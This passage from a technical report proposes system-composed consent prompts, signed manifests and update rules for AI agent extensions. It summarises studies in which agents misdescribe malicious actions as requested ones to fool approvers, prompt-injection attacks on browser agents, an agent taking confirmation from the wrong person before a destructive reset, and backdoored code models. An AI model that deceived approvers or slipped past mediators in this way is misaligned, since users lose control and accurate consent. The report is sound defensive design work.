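*Method for executing trust-path commands*, a Digital Equipment Corporation patent document by Zurko, Mason and colleagues, describes something close to a system-composed prompt. Untrusted code parses the user's command and passes the result to the trusted computing base, which shows the user what it is about to do and asks for confirmation. This keeps parsing, which is complicated, out of the trusted code. By the same logic, a model could help a publisher prepare Receipt Filer's manifest, as long as the host displays what the manifest contains.

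Digital signatures raise a similar problem, because a program can display one document and sign another. The requirement that the two match is called "what you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS). Josang and Alfayyadh (2008), in *Robust WYSIWYS*, argue that signing on a general-purpose computer is untrustworthy in principle, since it is extremely difficult to tell whether anyone has tampered with the machine. They propose a method to ensure that the documents match, but it works directly only on plain text. Documents with richer formatting first need a precisely defined layout language.

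In *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues call the slogan "what you see is what you sign" "intrinsically wrong", because a signer never sees the bits she signs, only one of several possible representations of them. This applies to permissions too. A manifest is structured data with no natural appearance, so someone has to choose the rules that turn it into words, and those rules need as much protection as the data. In *What You See Is What You Sign*, Scheibelhofer protected the display rules for documents in XML, a format for structured data, by using signed stylesheets (files that determine how data appears on screen).

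According to the thesis *WYSIWYS Extensions to the Estonian ID Card Browser Signing Architecture*, Estonians who sign documents online through browser extensions cannot verify what they are signing. They sign a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the document, which the service provider supplies. This is convenient, but it doesn't protect signers from a provider who submits the hash of a document they would have refused to sign. A user who copies a skill folder after reading only its description is in much the same position.

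Hardware wallets are small devices that hold the keys to someone's cryptocurrency. Weng describes how a secure chip sends transaction details directly to the wallet's own screen, so software on the computer can't change them on the way. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) explains that European rules for remote payments similarly require the authentication code to be linked to the amount and the payee. The payer must see both, and changing either one invalidates the code.

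### Consent Integrity

Weng's paper, published in June 2026, applies these ideas to coding agents and calls the resulting property Consent Integrity. Let *A* be an action with real consequences, such as running a command. A mediator, meaning trusted software between the agent and the computer, computes a description of it, *R*(*A*). The system has Consent Integrity if four conditions hold for every such action:

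1. Truthful rendering: the user sees *R*(*A*), which the mediator computes from *A* itself and never from the agent's account of it.
2. Faithfulness: *R*(*A*) includes the facts that matter for security. Weng lists network traffic and its destinations, running downloaded code, reading credentials, irreversible destruction, gaining higher privileges, and writing outside the trusted workspace.
3. Trusted path: the user reads *R*(*A*) and answers over a channel that the agent cannot draw on, cover or answer automatically.
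4. Binding: no different action *A*′ can run under the approval she gave for *R*(*A*).

A system that misses any one of these requirements can fail even if it meets the rest. An accurate description is of little use if the agent can cover it with another window or swap the command after the user clicks.

Weng points out two reasons why composing a prompt is harder for agents than for wallets. In a wallet, the suspect software sits between the transaction and the screen, but in an agent it writes the summary. People can also understand a wallet transaction after light decoding, since it is largely an amount and a destination, whereas an agent's action may be an obscure command or one deliberately encoded to be unreadable. The mediator has to work out what the command would do without asking the agent.

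No analyser can do that for every action. Weng's standard example is a compiled program whose inner workings the mediator can't read. The paper therefore defines a weaker version of Consent Integrity, relative to a given analyser *D*. Its faithfulness condition requires only the facts that *D* can reliably extract, and the other three conditions stay the same. If *D* can't classify an action, the mediator must show it as uninspectable or high-risk.

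The aim is to prevent silent approval bypasses, in which a security-relevant action runs after approval even though the mediator neither showed the relevant fact nor flagged the action. The user may learn that the system can't explain something, but she should never see a harmless-looking description of an action the analyser failed to understand.

### Silent passes and unnecessary prompts

Weng's prototype fell well short of that aim. Its analyser strips out padding, undoes common encodings and reads any local script that a command refers to. In Weng's tests on two independent collections of commands, the analyser silently passed 10.0% of 1,330 known abuses of ordinary Unix tools and marked 87.0% of 28,798 examples of normal use as uninspectable.

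Both numbers depend largely on a trust list of tools whose commands may run without a prompt if they appear harmless. Every silent pass involved a tool on the list, and most of the uninspectable commands involved tools missing from it. A longer list would reduce prompts but let more abuses through. Weng concludes that a mediator that only examines actions at the boundary can adjust this trade-off but can't eliminate it.

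Weng did not test the prototype with people or live commercial agents. The prototype also omits the trusted path and full interception, which ensures that the agent cannot bypass the mediator. The security argument depends on both, and Weng assumed them. An earlier version had no silent passes on Weng's own test set but still missed common abuses, so the 10.0% from outside material is the more informative result.

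*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) supplies some of the missing parts by adding a system-composed prompt to a working web browser that an agent controls. Just before the agent submits a form, trusted code reads the recipient, amount and destination from the form itself and displays them in the browser's own interface, where the web page can't draw. The default choice is "Deny". When the form goes out, the browser compares the recipient and amount with the approved ones and stops if they differ. Across the models tested, attacks succeeded in 68% to 100% of runs without the card and in none with it. However, the researchers wrote the 24 scenarios themselves, and a program stood in for the user. The result is good evidence that the card displayed the necessary facts, but it doesn't show that a person would have acted on them.

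Kodathala and colleagues compared prompts written by the agent with prompts written by fixed software. They replayed attacks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark, and had the agent describe each malicious action as the one the user had requested. The attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the approver saw the agent's description, and 3% of the time when a separate gateway composed the prompt from the real action. The attacks that succeeded with the gateway all used actions that its policy allowed without asking. Here too the approver was a program, which compared what it saw with the assigned task more carefully than any person would.

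### From a single action to an installation

These systems all deal with actions during a task. The procedure proposed below adapts Weng's conditions to installation and borrows several details from Kodathala and colleagues' gateway. Neither paper tested this procedure.

Let *M* be the manifest, *s* its signature and *K* the publisher's public key. *P* is the set of requested permissions, *p*₁ to *pₙ*, and *T* is the host's fixed table of sentences. *H* is a hash function such as SHA-256, for which it is practically impossible to find two different inputs with the same hash.

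| Step | In notation | For Receipt Filer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Verify the manifest | Continue only if *s* is valid for *M* under *K* | The host checks that nobody has altered the file since the publisher signed it |
| 2. Reduce it to a standard form | *C* = Canon(*M*), which gives *P* = {*p*₁, …, *pₙ*} | The host gets three permissions, for a mail folder, a laptop folder and an accounting site |
| 3. Look up each permission | *R*(*P*) = *T*(*p*₁), …, *T*(*pₙ*) | The table supplies three sentences; the host stops if it has no entry for a permission |
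| 4. Draw the result | Show *R*(*P*) on the trusted path | The sentences appear in the host's own window, outside the chat |
| 5. Take the answer | Accept or refuse, from the user only | Closing the window counts as refusing |
| 6. Store a consent record | *h* = *H*(*C*, *P*), kept with *P* | The host saves what the translator approved where the agent can't change it |
| 7. Check every later action | Allow *A* only if it falls within *P* and the current hash still equals *h* | The host blocks a message to any other site |

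Step 2 needs a standard form because files that contain the same permissions in a different order or with different spacing have different hashes. Kodathala and colleagues use RFC 8785, a published standard for writing JSON, a common data format, in exactly one way. They found that in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which departs slightly from such a standard, three of five sample decimal numbers would produce different hashes in a checker written in another programming language. The checker would then reject a valid approval, which is inconvenient but safe.

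This step must also determine what each name refers to. "Receipts" might be one folder on the translator's laptop and another on someone else's, or it might be a link to an unexpected location. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway converts folder names to full paths and follows links where it can. The host should do the same with the folder the translator chooses, which is why *h* covers both the publisher's manifest and the permissions as they apply to her machine.

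The table in step 3 has a precedent in SkillGuard, which Pan and colleagues gave a fixed set of permission types modelled on Android's manifests. Besides files and websites, these cover cameras, keyboards, handing tasks to other agents, and installing commands that the host runs automatically. The table must also give every permission a different result, so that *T*(*p*) ≠ *T*(*q*) whenever *p* ≠ *q*. Otherwise the user could see the same screen for a narrow request and a broad one. Kodathala and colleagues test their prompts for this property, and found that the Model Context Protocol's Python toolkit lacks it because the toolkit passes on whatever message the server writes. Two different payments could therefore produce identical requests for approval.

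A fixed sentence still has gaps for names of folders or websites, which the publisher may have chosen. The gateway's prompts put these names in quotation marks, make invisible characters visible and shorten very long names, with a button to expand them. If a permission isn't in the table, the host could label it uninspectable, following Weng, but stopping the installation is better because a user can do little with a permission that the host doesn't recognise.

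Step 4 raises the question of which component prompts the user. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) similarly proposes that skills declare permissions and the software running the agent enforces them. But it suggests that "the agent could prompt the user" based on the skill's functionality and trustworthiness. If "the agent" means the model, the model would again control the wording, having just read the publisher's text. Where the prompt appears also matters. Weng considers the trusted path strongest on a separate device and weakest in a plain text terminal on a shared machine, which is a problem for coding agents that run there.

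An agent can also ask the wrong person in step 5. Kodathala and colleagues cite a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week study in which researchers attacked live agents. One agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, but both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, not the agent's owner. A "yes" in chat is therefore not enough. If an agent can operate the mouse and keyboard, the host must also distinguish the agent's clicks from the user's.

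Approving on a phone would keep the answer out of the agent's reach. In Kodathala and colleagues' experiments, a second device gave no measurable benefit over a trusted prompt on the same computer, but none of their attacks took control of the computer's display, so the experiments were unlikely to detect a benefit. An ordinary host window probably protects the translator well enough from a bad skill. Josang and Alfayyadh's warning about general-purpose computers still applies to malware that controls her whole laptop.

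### The consent record

The record in step 6 addresses the part of the consent gap that comes from later changes. Li and colleagues explain that approval attaches to a skill's identity and not to particular content, so it carries over when the skill changes. A stored hash lets the host detect a changed manifest, but the host can detect a changed script only if the manifest includes a hash of that script. The protection therefore depends on what the signature covers.

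Besides *h* and the permissions, a useful record would contain the publisher's key, the date and the version of the sentence table. The table version makes it possible to reconstruct exactly what the user read, even after the host's maker has reworded a sentence.

The host must keep the record of approvals where the agent cannot write. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes, the software frameworks on which developers build agents. They could measure how firmly an approval was tied to an action in eight approval mechanisms, and in four of these, the action could be changed after it was approved. By their reading, none of the runtimes produces a signed record that an outsider could verify. Most only note in the agent's saved state that the user said yes.

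The host must also refuse to load any extension that has no matching record. Otherwise, an agent with shell access could install a skill by copying its folder into place, and the user would never see the installation screen.

Step 7 departs most from Weng's design. Weng's binding condition requires two actions to be the same. At installation there is no action yet, so the host has to check whether each later action falls within what the user approved. The closest tested equivalent is the "allow similar" option in Kodathala and colleagues' gateway. When the user ticks it, the gateway creates a standing grant from the action she has just approved. Later actions must match that action in every detail except those the grant expressly leaves open, such as an amount up to a stated maximum. Recipients, accounts and folders always stay fixed. The grant lasts at most one session and covers a limited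 number of uses.

Their simulations suggest that such grants help attentive users and harm careless ones. In one test, an attacker tried to redirect a later message to a new recipient. One simulated approver read the main fields but sometimes missed a difference. This approver let the attack through 20% of the time without a grant and never with one. Another clicked "approve" without reading 30% of the time, and grants raised the attack's success against this approver from 30% to 70%, because one careless click also covered later actions. The researchers chose these error rates themselves, so the direction of the effects is more informative than their size. Both effects should be stronger for an installation, which lasts much longer than a session.

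### Why a list is easier to display, and harder to trust

At installation, the host can compose the prompt with a simple lookup that turns each permission into a sentence, because it starts with a finite list of permissions in a vocabulary its own maker defined. A runtime mediator, by contrast, has to work out what an arbitrary command will do.

Checking permissions in a manifest also mostly removes the trade-off in Weng's prototype. A mediator that encounters an unfamiliar command in the middle of a job must either interrupt the user or let the command run. But a host that finds an unfamiliar permission in a manifest can reject the manifest, and the publisher can correct it before anyone relies on the extension.

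This advantage depends on narrow permissions. If Receipt Filer requested the right to run any shell command, the lookup would still work, but the accurate sentence would be that the extension can do almost anything the translator can do on her computer. Unless a sandbox confined the shell, the limits on folders and websites would restrict very little. The host would then have to analyse individual commands at runtime, and would again have to choose between missing abuses and prompting constantly.

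Making sure the list is accurate is harder. Fixed software will turn an incomplete list into clear sentences without showing that anything is missing. According to Pandey and colleagues, most of the access a skill gets at installation isn't declared in any form that a user or marketplace can inspect beforehand. A host that built its prompts from today's declarations would therefore omit most of that access.

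Even an honest publisher can't predict everything an extension will do. *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (2026) points out that a traditional script performs the same computation on the same input, whereas an agent may act differently each time it runs the same skill. One of its examples is a skill that removes unused files. The agent has to decide which files are unused, and on some runs it may delete files the user still needs.

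A manifest can't list in advance the files an agent will delete, but it can name the one folder where the agent may delete files. That statement is true if the host blocks deletion everywhere else, whatever the agent decides to do. The sentences in an installation prompt are therefore best understood as outer limits on what the agent can do, and a host that doesn't enforce those limits has no basis for presenting them that way.

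A permission list can be accurate and enforced but still not show what the permissions do in combination. According to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), an action acceptable by itself can complete a sequence the user has forbidden, and approving actions one at a time can't reveal this. Suppose the translator has promised a client never to disclose the client's name. Receipt Filer may read the receipts folder and send data to the accounting site. She might accept both permissions without realising that the name appears on some of the receipts.

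The paper's remedy, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, organises the evidence around the consequence of the action awaiting approval. An installation prompt could more simply take a sentence from the table whenever an extension requests both a reading and a sending permission. The sentence would state that the extension can send what it reads to the permitted destination. The host's maker could write these sentences in advance because the number of combinations is limited. Ten kinds of reading and five kinds of sending, for example, would need fifty sentences.

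### What if the user doesn't understand it?

Evidence from online banking suggests that people often miss what a faithful display shows them. Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Josang (2010), in *Display Security for Online Transactions*, discuss a system in which the bank texts the customer the amount, the destination account and a code. She checks the details and types the code to confirm. The display is faithful because, if malware on her computer has changed the account number, the message shows the changed number. But in an experiment they report, about 21% of users did not notice that half the digits had changed. When only one digit in eight had changed, 61% of the attacks succeeded.

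Those customers at least knew the correct account number. The translator has nothing to compare Receipt Filer's request with, so she must judge whether a receipt tool should have this access at all. But the name of a mail folder means more to her than a string of digits, so the banking figures don't apply directly to her. Alzomai and colleagues responded by having software on the phone make the comparison. An agent host can likewise check signatures and compare versions itself, and ask the user only the questions that depend on what she wants.

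Kodathala and colleagues also simulated an approver who believed the agent's explanation whenever it was on the screen. Attacks on that approver succeeded 54% of the time with both the trusted prompt and the agent's own description. Removing the explanation lowered this to 5%. When they used 15 language models as approvers, the explanation made almost no difference, because the models read the trusted fields. It is unclear whether people behave more like the simulated approver or the language models.

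More detail can also lead to mistaken refusals. The same 15 models rejected 30% of attacks when they saw the agent's description and 98% when they saw the trusted prompt. But they also rejected 16% of harmless requests with the trusted prompt, compared with none with the description. Most of these refusals were an artefact of the test, whose messages contained placeholder text that only the trusted prompt revealed. Still, some users will probably refuse a useful extension because an accurate sentence sounds alarming.

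None of this makes a model-written prompt safer. If the description is false, reading it carefully only makes the user more confident in a mistake. The host's maker can also test each fixed sentence on real users and rewrite the ones they misread, but nobody can do that for every sentence a model might produce. If the host enforces the permissions, a misunderstanding does less harm. The translator might wrongly believe that Receipt Filer reads only new receipts, but it still couldn't open the rest of her mail.

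## What does a signed manifest prove, and what happens when it changes?

A host that writes its own prompt depends on the manifest it reads. If someone edits Receipt Filer's permissions before the manifest reaches the translator's laptop, the host will describe the wrong permissions. Digital signatures are the usual protection against this, and they build on hashing.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a fingerprint of fixed length, and changing one letter of the file gives a very different fingerprint. For example, SHA-256 turns the word "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 characters beginning 185f8db3.

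Anyone can compute a hash, though, so a hash alone doesn't show who made a file. An attacker who can replace Receipt Filer on a download site can usually also replace the hash printed next to it. A signature solves this problem with a pair of keys. The publisher signs the file with a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and an attacker can't produce a valid one without the private key.

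### A signed skill

Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, applies this to skills. The scheme treats a skill as three things together:

Skill = (*M*, *content*, *σ*)

*M* is the manifest, *content* is the SKILL.md file with any scripts it refers to, and *σ* is a signature over both. The manifest has five mandatory fields: a label, a list of capabilities (here, permissions), a signer, a version and a verification level. For Receipt Filer it might look like this:

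```json
{
  "name": "Receipt Filer",
  "label": {"rank": "private", "compartments": ["bookkeeping"], "releasability": []},
  "caps": [
    "mail.read(Receipts)",
    "fs.write.rev(~/Documents/Receipts)",
    "net.egress(books.example)"
  ],
  "signer": "receipt-filer-key-1",
  "version": 1,
  "verification": "UNVERIFIED"
}
```

The name is an addition to the five mandatory fields, because the host needs some way to recognise two manifests as versions of the same extension.

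The label classifies the skill by sensitivity, a practice from military computing, and the host compares the label with the user's clearance. This suits an organisation with several levels of access but does very little for a translator working alone.

The "caps" field lists the permissions. Metere proposes a minimal vocabulary of nine, including contacting a named website, reading under a given folder, starting another program and making a payment. It separates writing that the host can undo (fs.write.rev) from deleting or overwriting (fs.write.irrev). It has no entry for reading one mail folder, so this report uses an invented one, mail.read. The nearest existing entry, tool.invoke, could name a mail tool but couldn't limit it to one folder. Hosts may add entries, but a host rejects any manifest containing an entry it doesn't recognise.

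The signer field identifies a key in the trust root, the host's list of accepted keys. The version is a whole number that may only increase. The verification level records how far anyone has checked the skill's behaviour against the permissions it lists, from UNVERIFIED through DECLARED and TESTED to FORMAL. At the DECLARED level, a trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches that it stays within its permissions.

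The signature has to cover the content as well as the manifest. If it covered only the manifest, an attacker could replace the script and leave the manifest unchanged. The host would find a valid signature, show the translator three accurate sentences and then load the attacker's script. Enforcement would limit the damage, but the script could still falsify her accounts.

A publisher can also protect files indirectly by signing a manifest that contains their hashes. jdx.dev's *Introducing packslip* (2026) describes a format for signed software releases that puts a SHA-256 hash of each download in the manifest. This protects the downloads only if the installer checks each one against its hash. For an agent skill, a packslip manifest instead names a folder at a specific commit in the publisher's code repository.

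The host must also take the permission list from the files it has verified. *Package security problems for AI agents* (2026) includes "manifest confusion" among the problems that agent extensions inherit from older software registries. This occurs when a registry displays one manifest but the package contains another. If the host built its prompt from the registry's copy, the translator could approve a list that doesn't match the package she installs.

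Software that a skill fetches from elsewhere is harder to cover with a signature. According to *Skills registry threat models* (2026), one skill can depend on packages from several package managers, and installing it runs install commands for each of them. A signature over SKILL.md and its scripts stays valid even if the contents of those packages change. To detect such changes, the publisher would also have to record the packages' hashes in the manifest, and the host would have to refuse any package that didn't match.

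### Changing one permission after signing

Metere sets out seven checks for loading a skill. Applied to Receipt Filer, they run as follows:

1. The host reads the manifest in its standard form. It stops if a mandatory field is missing or if it finds a field it doesn't know.
2. It looks up receipt-filer-key-1 in the trust root and stops if the key isn't there.
3. It checks *σ* with that key, over the manifest and the content together.
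4. It checks that this signer may sign material with this label.
5. It checks that the user may load material with this label.
6. It checks that this signer may claim the stated verification level.
7. It passes the three permissions to the software that enforces them.

A failure at any step stops the process and leaves a record. In Metere's design, the host runs all seven steps at startup, before it reads any outside input. An installation prompt would naturally come between steps 6 and 7, so that the permissions take effect only if the translator agrees.

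If an attacker changes "mail.read(Receipts)" to "mail.read(*)", which would open the whole mailbox, the manifest still passes the first two steps because it has the right fields and names an accepted key. It fails the third step because the signature was made for the original bytes, so the translator never sees the prompt.

The attacker could instead sign the edited manifest with a new key and put that key's name in the signer field. The signature would be mathematically valid, but the host would stop at step 2 because the new key isn't in the trust root. Stealing the publisher's private key would work, but Metere explicitly excludes stolen keys from the threats the scheme addresses.

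An attacker can also remove the signature if the host doesn't require one. UAAPS's *Signing*, part of a proposed package format for agents, gives an example configuration that always requires a checksum (a hash) but doesn't require a signature, and only warns when a signature fails. With those settings, an attacker who could replace both the package and its checksum could get the edited manifest installed. Hosts therefore have to require signatures by default, because the people who most need that protection won't know to turn it on.

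### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key approved these exact bytes, and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't prove that the publisher is honest, that the permission list is complete or that the extension is safe. The *packslip backend* documentation for mise, a program that installs developers' tools, likewise says that verification establishes who published a release and that the download matches it, but not that the software is safe. jdx.dev adds that verification can't show whether a skill gives an agent good instructions.

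Software with valid signatures has often done harm. In 2019, attackers broke into the systems that SolarWinds used to build Orion, its network-management software. In early 2020, they added a back door to Orion updates, which SolarWinds then signed as usual. The company estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed them. The Stuxnet worm, which security researchers discovered in 2010, included components signed with keys that its makers had apparently stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies. Checking the signatures would have revealed nothing wrong in either case.

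Metere cites a case closer to agents, in which researchers hid back doors in signed code-completion models and evaded strong automated detection. Metere concludes that a host should treat every skill as untrusted code, signed or not, until somebody has verified its behaviour. Under this rule, an unverified skill needs a person's approval for each irreversible action, even one its manifest lists. That is stricter than the installation prompt proposed above, which lets Receipt Filer contact its accounting site without asking every time once the translator has accepted. Metere acknowledges that people who are constantly asked for approval will start agreeing without reading, and relies on verification to reduce the number of requests.

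A manifest's signature is valid even if the publisher forgot to list the accounting site. On a host that doesn't enforce the manifest, Receipt Filer would still reach the site, and the signature would make the incomplete list look trustworthy.

### Who vouches for the key?

Checking a signature requires a public key. Publishers can make their own keys, so the user needs some reason to connect a key with a person or company. agentsec's *Quickstart*, a guide to packaging agent extensions, creates a key pair for developers and warns that signing with it proves integrity but doesn't tie the signature to a verified identity. If the translator's host accepted any such key, an impostor could sign a fake Receipt Filer as easily as the real publisher could sign the genuine one.

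The output of signing tools can make this difficult to notice. MongoDB tells users who check one of its packages with a common tool to expect "Good signature", followed by the company's name and the word "unknown" in brackets, because the user hasn't yet decided to trust the key. A programmer may understand what "unknown" means here, but the translator would probably stop reading at "good" and miss it.

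One improvement is to sign with a name that people can recognise. PyPA's *Attestation internals*, which documents signing for Python packages, describes the aim as showing that Alice signed a package, where older schemes could only give a key number. The registry expects the signature to come from the same identity that published the package, such as a particular automated workflow in a GitHub repository. This ties a release to a project, but the translator still has to work out whether that project belongs to the company she has in mind.

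A store can vouch for an extension by signing it. DI Management's *How Mozilla signs Add-ons* examines a signed extension for the Firefox browser and finds that Mozilla created a new certificate for that one add-on and signed that certificate with its own. The developer never holds the private key, so stealing the developer's files isn't enough to forge a new version. Users then need to trust only Mozilla, but this also concentrates the risk. *Package security problems for AI agents* describes how a compromised registry could serve "signed-looking" manifests with altered components.

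Organisations often prefer to keep their own list of trusted signers. Metere's trust root works this way, and its signers need not be publishers, since an operator's security team can examine a skill and sign it. Bernstein's *MCP server signing and supply-chain scan* documents a similar control for MCP servers, in which the operator supplies a set of trusted publisher keys and the software applies that policy before it starts a third-party server. This works well where somebody has the job of keeping the list. The translator has no security team, so her host's maker or a store would have to keep the list for her.

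packslip lets outside reviewers add their approval. A "stamper" is a service that signs a list of releases it accepts, and a company can forbid any release without a stamp. According to mise's *Verification and policy*, a stamp must contain a hash of the release and never replaces the publisher's own signature. This is better than having the store sign alone, because a corrupt reviewer still can't alter what the publisher signed. How much a stamp is worth depends on the reviewer. As jdx.dev points out, an automated scan for vulnerabilities and a manual review are different things.

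A public transparency log is a record of signatures that anyone can inspect. It doesn't show that a publisher is trustworthy, but it makes signing in secret much harder. Sigstore, a free signing service, combines a log with short-lived certificates. Sigstore's *Spec* explains that a signer proves an identity, receives a certificate for a single use, signs and gets the signature timestamped. The verifier then checks that the timestamp falls within the certificate's short life. The publisher has no long-term key to lose. If a thief takes over the publisher's account and signs something with it, the real owner may notice the signature in the log.

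For someone like the translator, the most practical combination is probably a publisher's signature, a store that matches the signature to a verified name, and an entry in a public log. Each catches a failure the others miss, and she doesn't have to handle any keys.

### Signing in 2026

Several formats for agent software support signatures, but most leave signing optional, and few of the signed files contain a permission list.

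An MCP bundle is a zip archive that holds a local MCP server and a manifest. Anthropic compares installing one in its desktop application to adding a browser extension. *Mcpb.Cli 0.3.5*, the NuGet page for a command-line tool that makes these bundles, lists signing as optional. The tool has commands to sign a bundle, verify it and remove the signature, and it accepts self-signed certificates, which only the signer vouches for.

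The Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents from different makers work together, supports signed agent cards. A card describes a remote agent, including the address to contact and the login method it requires. *Card Signing*, from the agent-building toolkit AG2, warns that anyone who tampers with a card could redirect calls to another machine, drop a login requirement or advertise abilities the agent doesn't have. Developers using AG2 must switch on card signing and card checking separately. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* says that under version 1.0 of the protocol, publishers may sign cards and clients should verify any signature they find. The article adds that clients need their own rules about which signers to accept and what to do when a key is revoked.

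The cards use RFC 8785, the same standard form for data that Kodathala and colleagues chose for approvals. According to Common Agent Runtime's *car-a2a 0.6.0*, this lets programs in Rust and Python check each other's signatures reliably.

packslip is the most complete of these systems in ordinary use, and its version 1 specification is stable. Its example manifest includes an agent skill, but no permissions. The installer downloads a tool's skills by default and leaves it to the user to connect them to an agent. That extra step is a real choice, although the user makes it without being told what the skill will access.

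Signed permission lists exist in smaller projects. agentsec produces a permission manifest and a signature for each extension, and links between signatures and verified identities are planned for later. In *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for communication between agents, the distributor of a skill signs a statement that includes the system capabilities the skill needs. Metere based the trust scheme on enclawed, an open-source framework that already includes signed modules. None of these is evidence that a major host would display such a list to users before installation.

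### When an update asks for more

A signature also doesn't expire on its own. The signature on version 1 of Receipt Filer will still be valid after the publisher has discovered a serious flaw and released version 2, so an attacker could offer people the old version. Metere's rising version number prevents this. Once a host has encountered version 2, it rejects version 1, even though the signature is valid. A new laptop has no record of version 2, so the protection is weaker on first installation.

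Hosts can also pin an extension, which means recording the exact hash they accepted and refusing anything else. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) takes this furthest. Its system computes one hash from the identity, version, code hash and permissions of all an agent's skills. The agent keeps its access only while the current hash equals the certified one:

*H*(current skills) = *H*(certified skills)

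Changes to the agent's memory or the user's preferences don't affect the hash, but any change to the agent's skills cuts off access. This rule is sensible for an organisation that certifies its agents. But under it, the translator would face a new question after every spelling correction, and most would concern changes she couldn't assess.

When an update to a Chrome extension adds a permission that would produce a new warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts. Other updates install silently. Android accepts an update only if it is signed with the same key, or with a new key approved with the old one, and it normally refuses a lower version number. Since 2015, Android has prompted users about sensitive permissions when an app first needs them, so an update can install without a prompt and request more access later. Android has also granted a new permission automatically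 when the app already held a related one, so an app that could read contacts might gain the right to edit them.

These precedents suggest the following rules for agent extensions. They are a proposal, and nobody has tested them as a set.

| Change since the translator agreed | What the host does |
|---|---|
| New instructions or scripts, same permissions and signer | Installs the update and adds a new consent record that refers to her earlier answer |
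| A permission removed or narrowed | Installs the update and tightens enforcement to match |
| A permission added or widened | Keeps the old version and asks her about the difference |
| A lower version number | Refuses |
| The same version number with different contents | Refuses |
| A signing key the host hasn't seen for this extension | Refuses, unless the old key has approved the new one |
| A new owner | Asks her again, even if the permissions are the same |

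The first row is the most debatable. New instructions can change an agent's behaviour considerably without needing any new permission, and the translator wouldn't be notified. packslip users can choose the same convenience by turning on automatic syncing, which updates a tool's skills along with the tool. jdx.dev suggests that people who want to review changed instructions keep copies under version control and leave syncing off, which is good advice for a programmer. Silent updates are acceptable for the translator only because enforcement limits what a bad update can do, so the first row would be a mistake on a host without enforcement.

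A short delay before installing a new release adds some protection, because other people may discover a malicious version in the meantime. According to jdx.dev, mise waits 24 hours by default before it selects a new release, which also delays urgent security fixes by a day.

Now suppose the translator starts working for clients abroad, and Receipt Filer's publisher releases a version that converts currencies. It needs to look up exchange rates on another website, so the new manifest differs in two places:

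```json
"version": 2,
"caps": [
  "mail.read(Receipts)",
  "fs.write.rev(~/Documents/Receipts)",
  "net.egress(books.example)",
  "net.egress(rates.example)"
]
```

The host checks the signature and finds that the same key signed both versions. It sees that 2 is higher than 1. Then it compares the old permissions, *P*₁, with the new ones, *P*₂. If version 2 asks for nothing beyond *P*₁, the host can install it without a question. Here the difference is one entry:

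*P*₂ \ *P*₁ = {net.egress(rates.example)}

The host has to compare what the permissions cover, not just how many there are. A version that replaced mail.read(Receipts) with mail.read(*) would still list three permissions but would give access to far more mail.

The translator should now see a prompt about the new website. The prompt should include the combined sentence for reading and sending, since Receipt Filer could now send her receipts there too. The publisher may intend to send only a date and the names of two currencies, which is all a currency site needs, but the permission as written lets the extension send more.

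If she refuses, the host can keep version 1 running. This respects her decision but may leave her without later security fixes. Chrome instead disables the extension, which avoids running old code but puts pressure on people who depend on it to accept. A host that enforces permissions can do better by installing version 2 and withholding the new permission. Currency conversion would then fail, but everything else should work if the publisher has written the extension to handle a missing permission.

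Asking users again when an extension's permissions grow gives publishers a reason to request everything at the start. Receipt Filer's publisher could have avoided the second prompt by listing the currency site in version 1, before the extension used it. Stores can discourage this by rejecting permissions that an extension doesn't yet use.

In Metere's scheme, a loaded skill can't change during a session. If the agent tries to edit one, the attempt counts as an irreversible action that needs approval, and the host logs the hashes from before and after. An approved edit creates a new skill, which must be verified before the next session.

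### Tools on a remote server

Unlike the packages discussed so far, a remote MCP server runs on its operator's machines, and the host fetches a list of its tools. The operator can add a tool, rewrite a description or change what an existing tool does without sending a new package to the translator's laptop. In March she might approve a server that offers "file receipt", then find in June that it also offers "send message". Remote servers are becoming the usual arrangement, since Anthropic recommends them over bundles for listing in its directory.

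Signatures can reveal some changes to a tool. In *InterSAGE*, the operator of a service signs a hash of each tool's interface, meaning the inputs it accepts and the results it returns. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* hashes the source code of open-source tools, but for closed-source ones it hashes only the public description: name, version and interface. Both methods would reveal a new "send message" tool, but if "file receipt" were closed-source, neither would reveal that it had begun to keep a copy of each receipt, because its name and interface would be unchanged.

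eyebrow, a scanner that looks for changes in agent extensions, has even less to work with. For a remote address it pins the server's certificate, which identifies the machine at the other end. Operators replace certificates routinely, so a new one may mean nothing. The tools can also change completely while the certificate stays the same.

A host can at least store a hash of the tool list that the user approved and ask for approval again if the list changes. It can also limit what it sends to the server, which works regardless of what the server's code does. If Receipt Filer were remote, the host could send it only messages from the receipts folder. The translator would still have to trust the operator with those messages, and the prompt should tell her so even if the interface is signed.

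### Revocation and new owners

Someone may need to revoke an approval because a version turns out to be dangerous or the signing key has been stolen. Agent software handles this poorly so far. In *Clawed and Dangerous*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 papers on the security of agents and related systems and found capability revocation among the weakest areas. Most of the research concerned attacks, benchmarks and particular defences.

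packslip has a workable method for withdrawing a bad version. The publisher signs a list of releases and marks the bad one as withdrawn, and that overrides any reviewer's stamp. mise also rejects a list that has expired or is older than one it has already accepted. If a list it once accepted for a project disappears, it reports an error, so an attacker can't undo a withdrawal by deleting the list. These rules concern which releases people can install. An agent host would also need to disable copies that are already running.

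Packages signed with a key may still show as verified after the key is withdrawn. Elastic, whose monitoring software installs signed packages, says that if its key changed, packages that had already passed the check would continue to show as verified until users installed new ones. This avoids breaking working systems, but if the key was changed because it had been stolen, some of the packages shown as verified could be the thief's.

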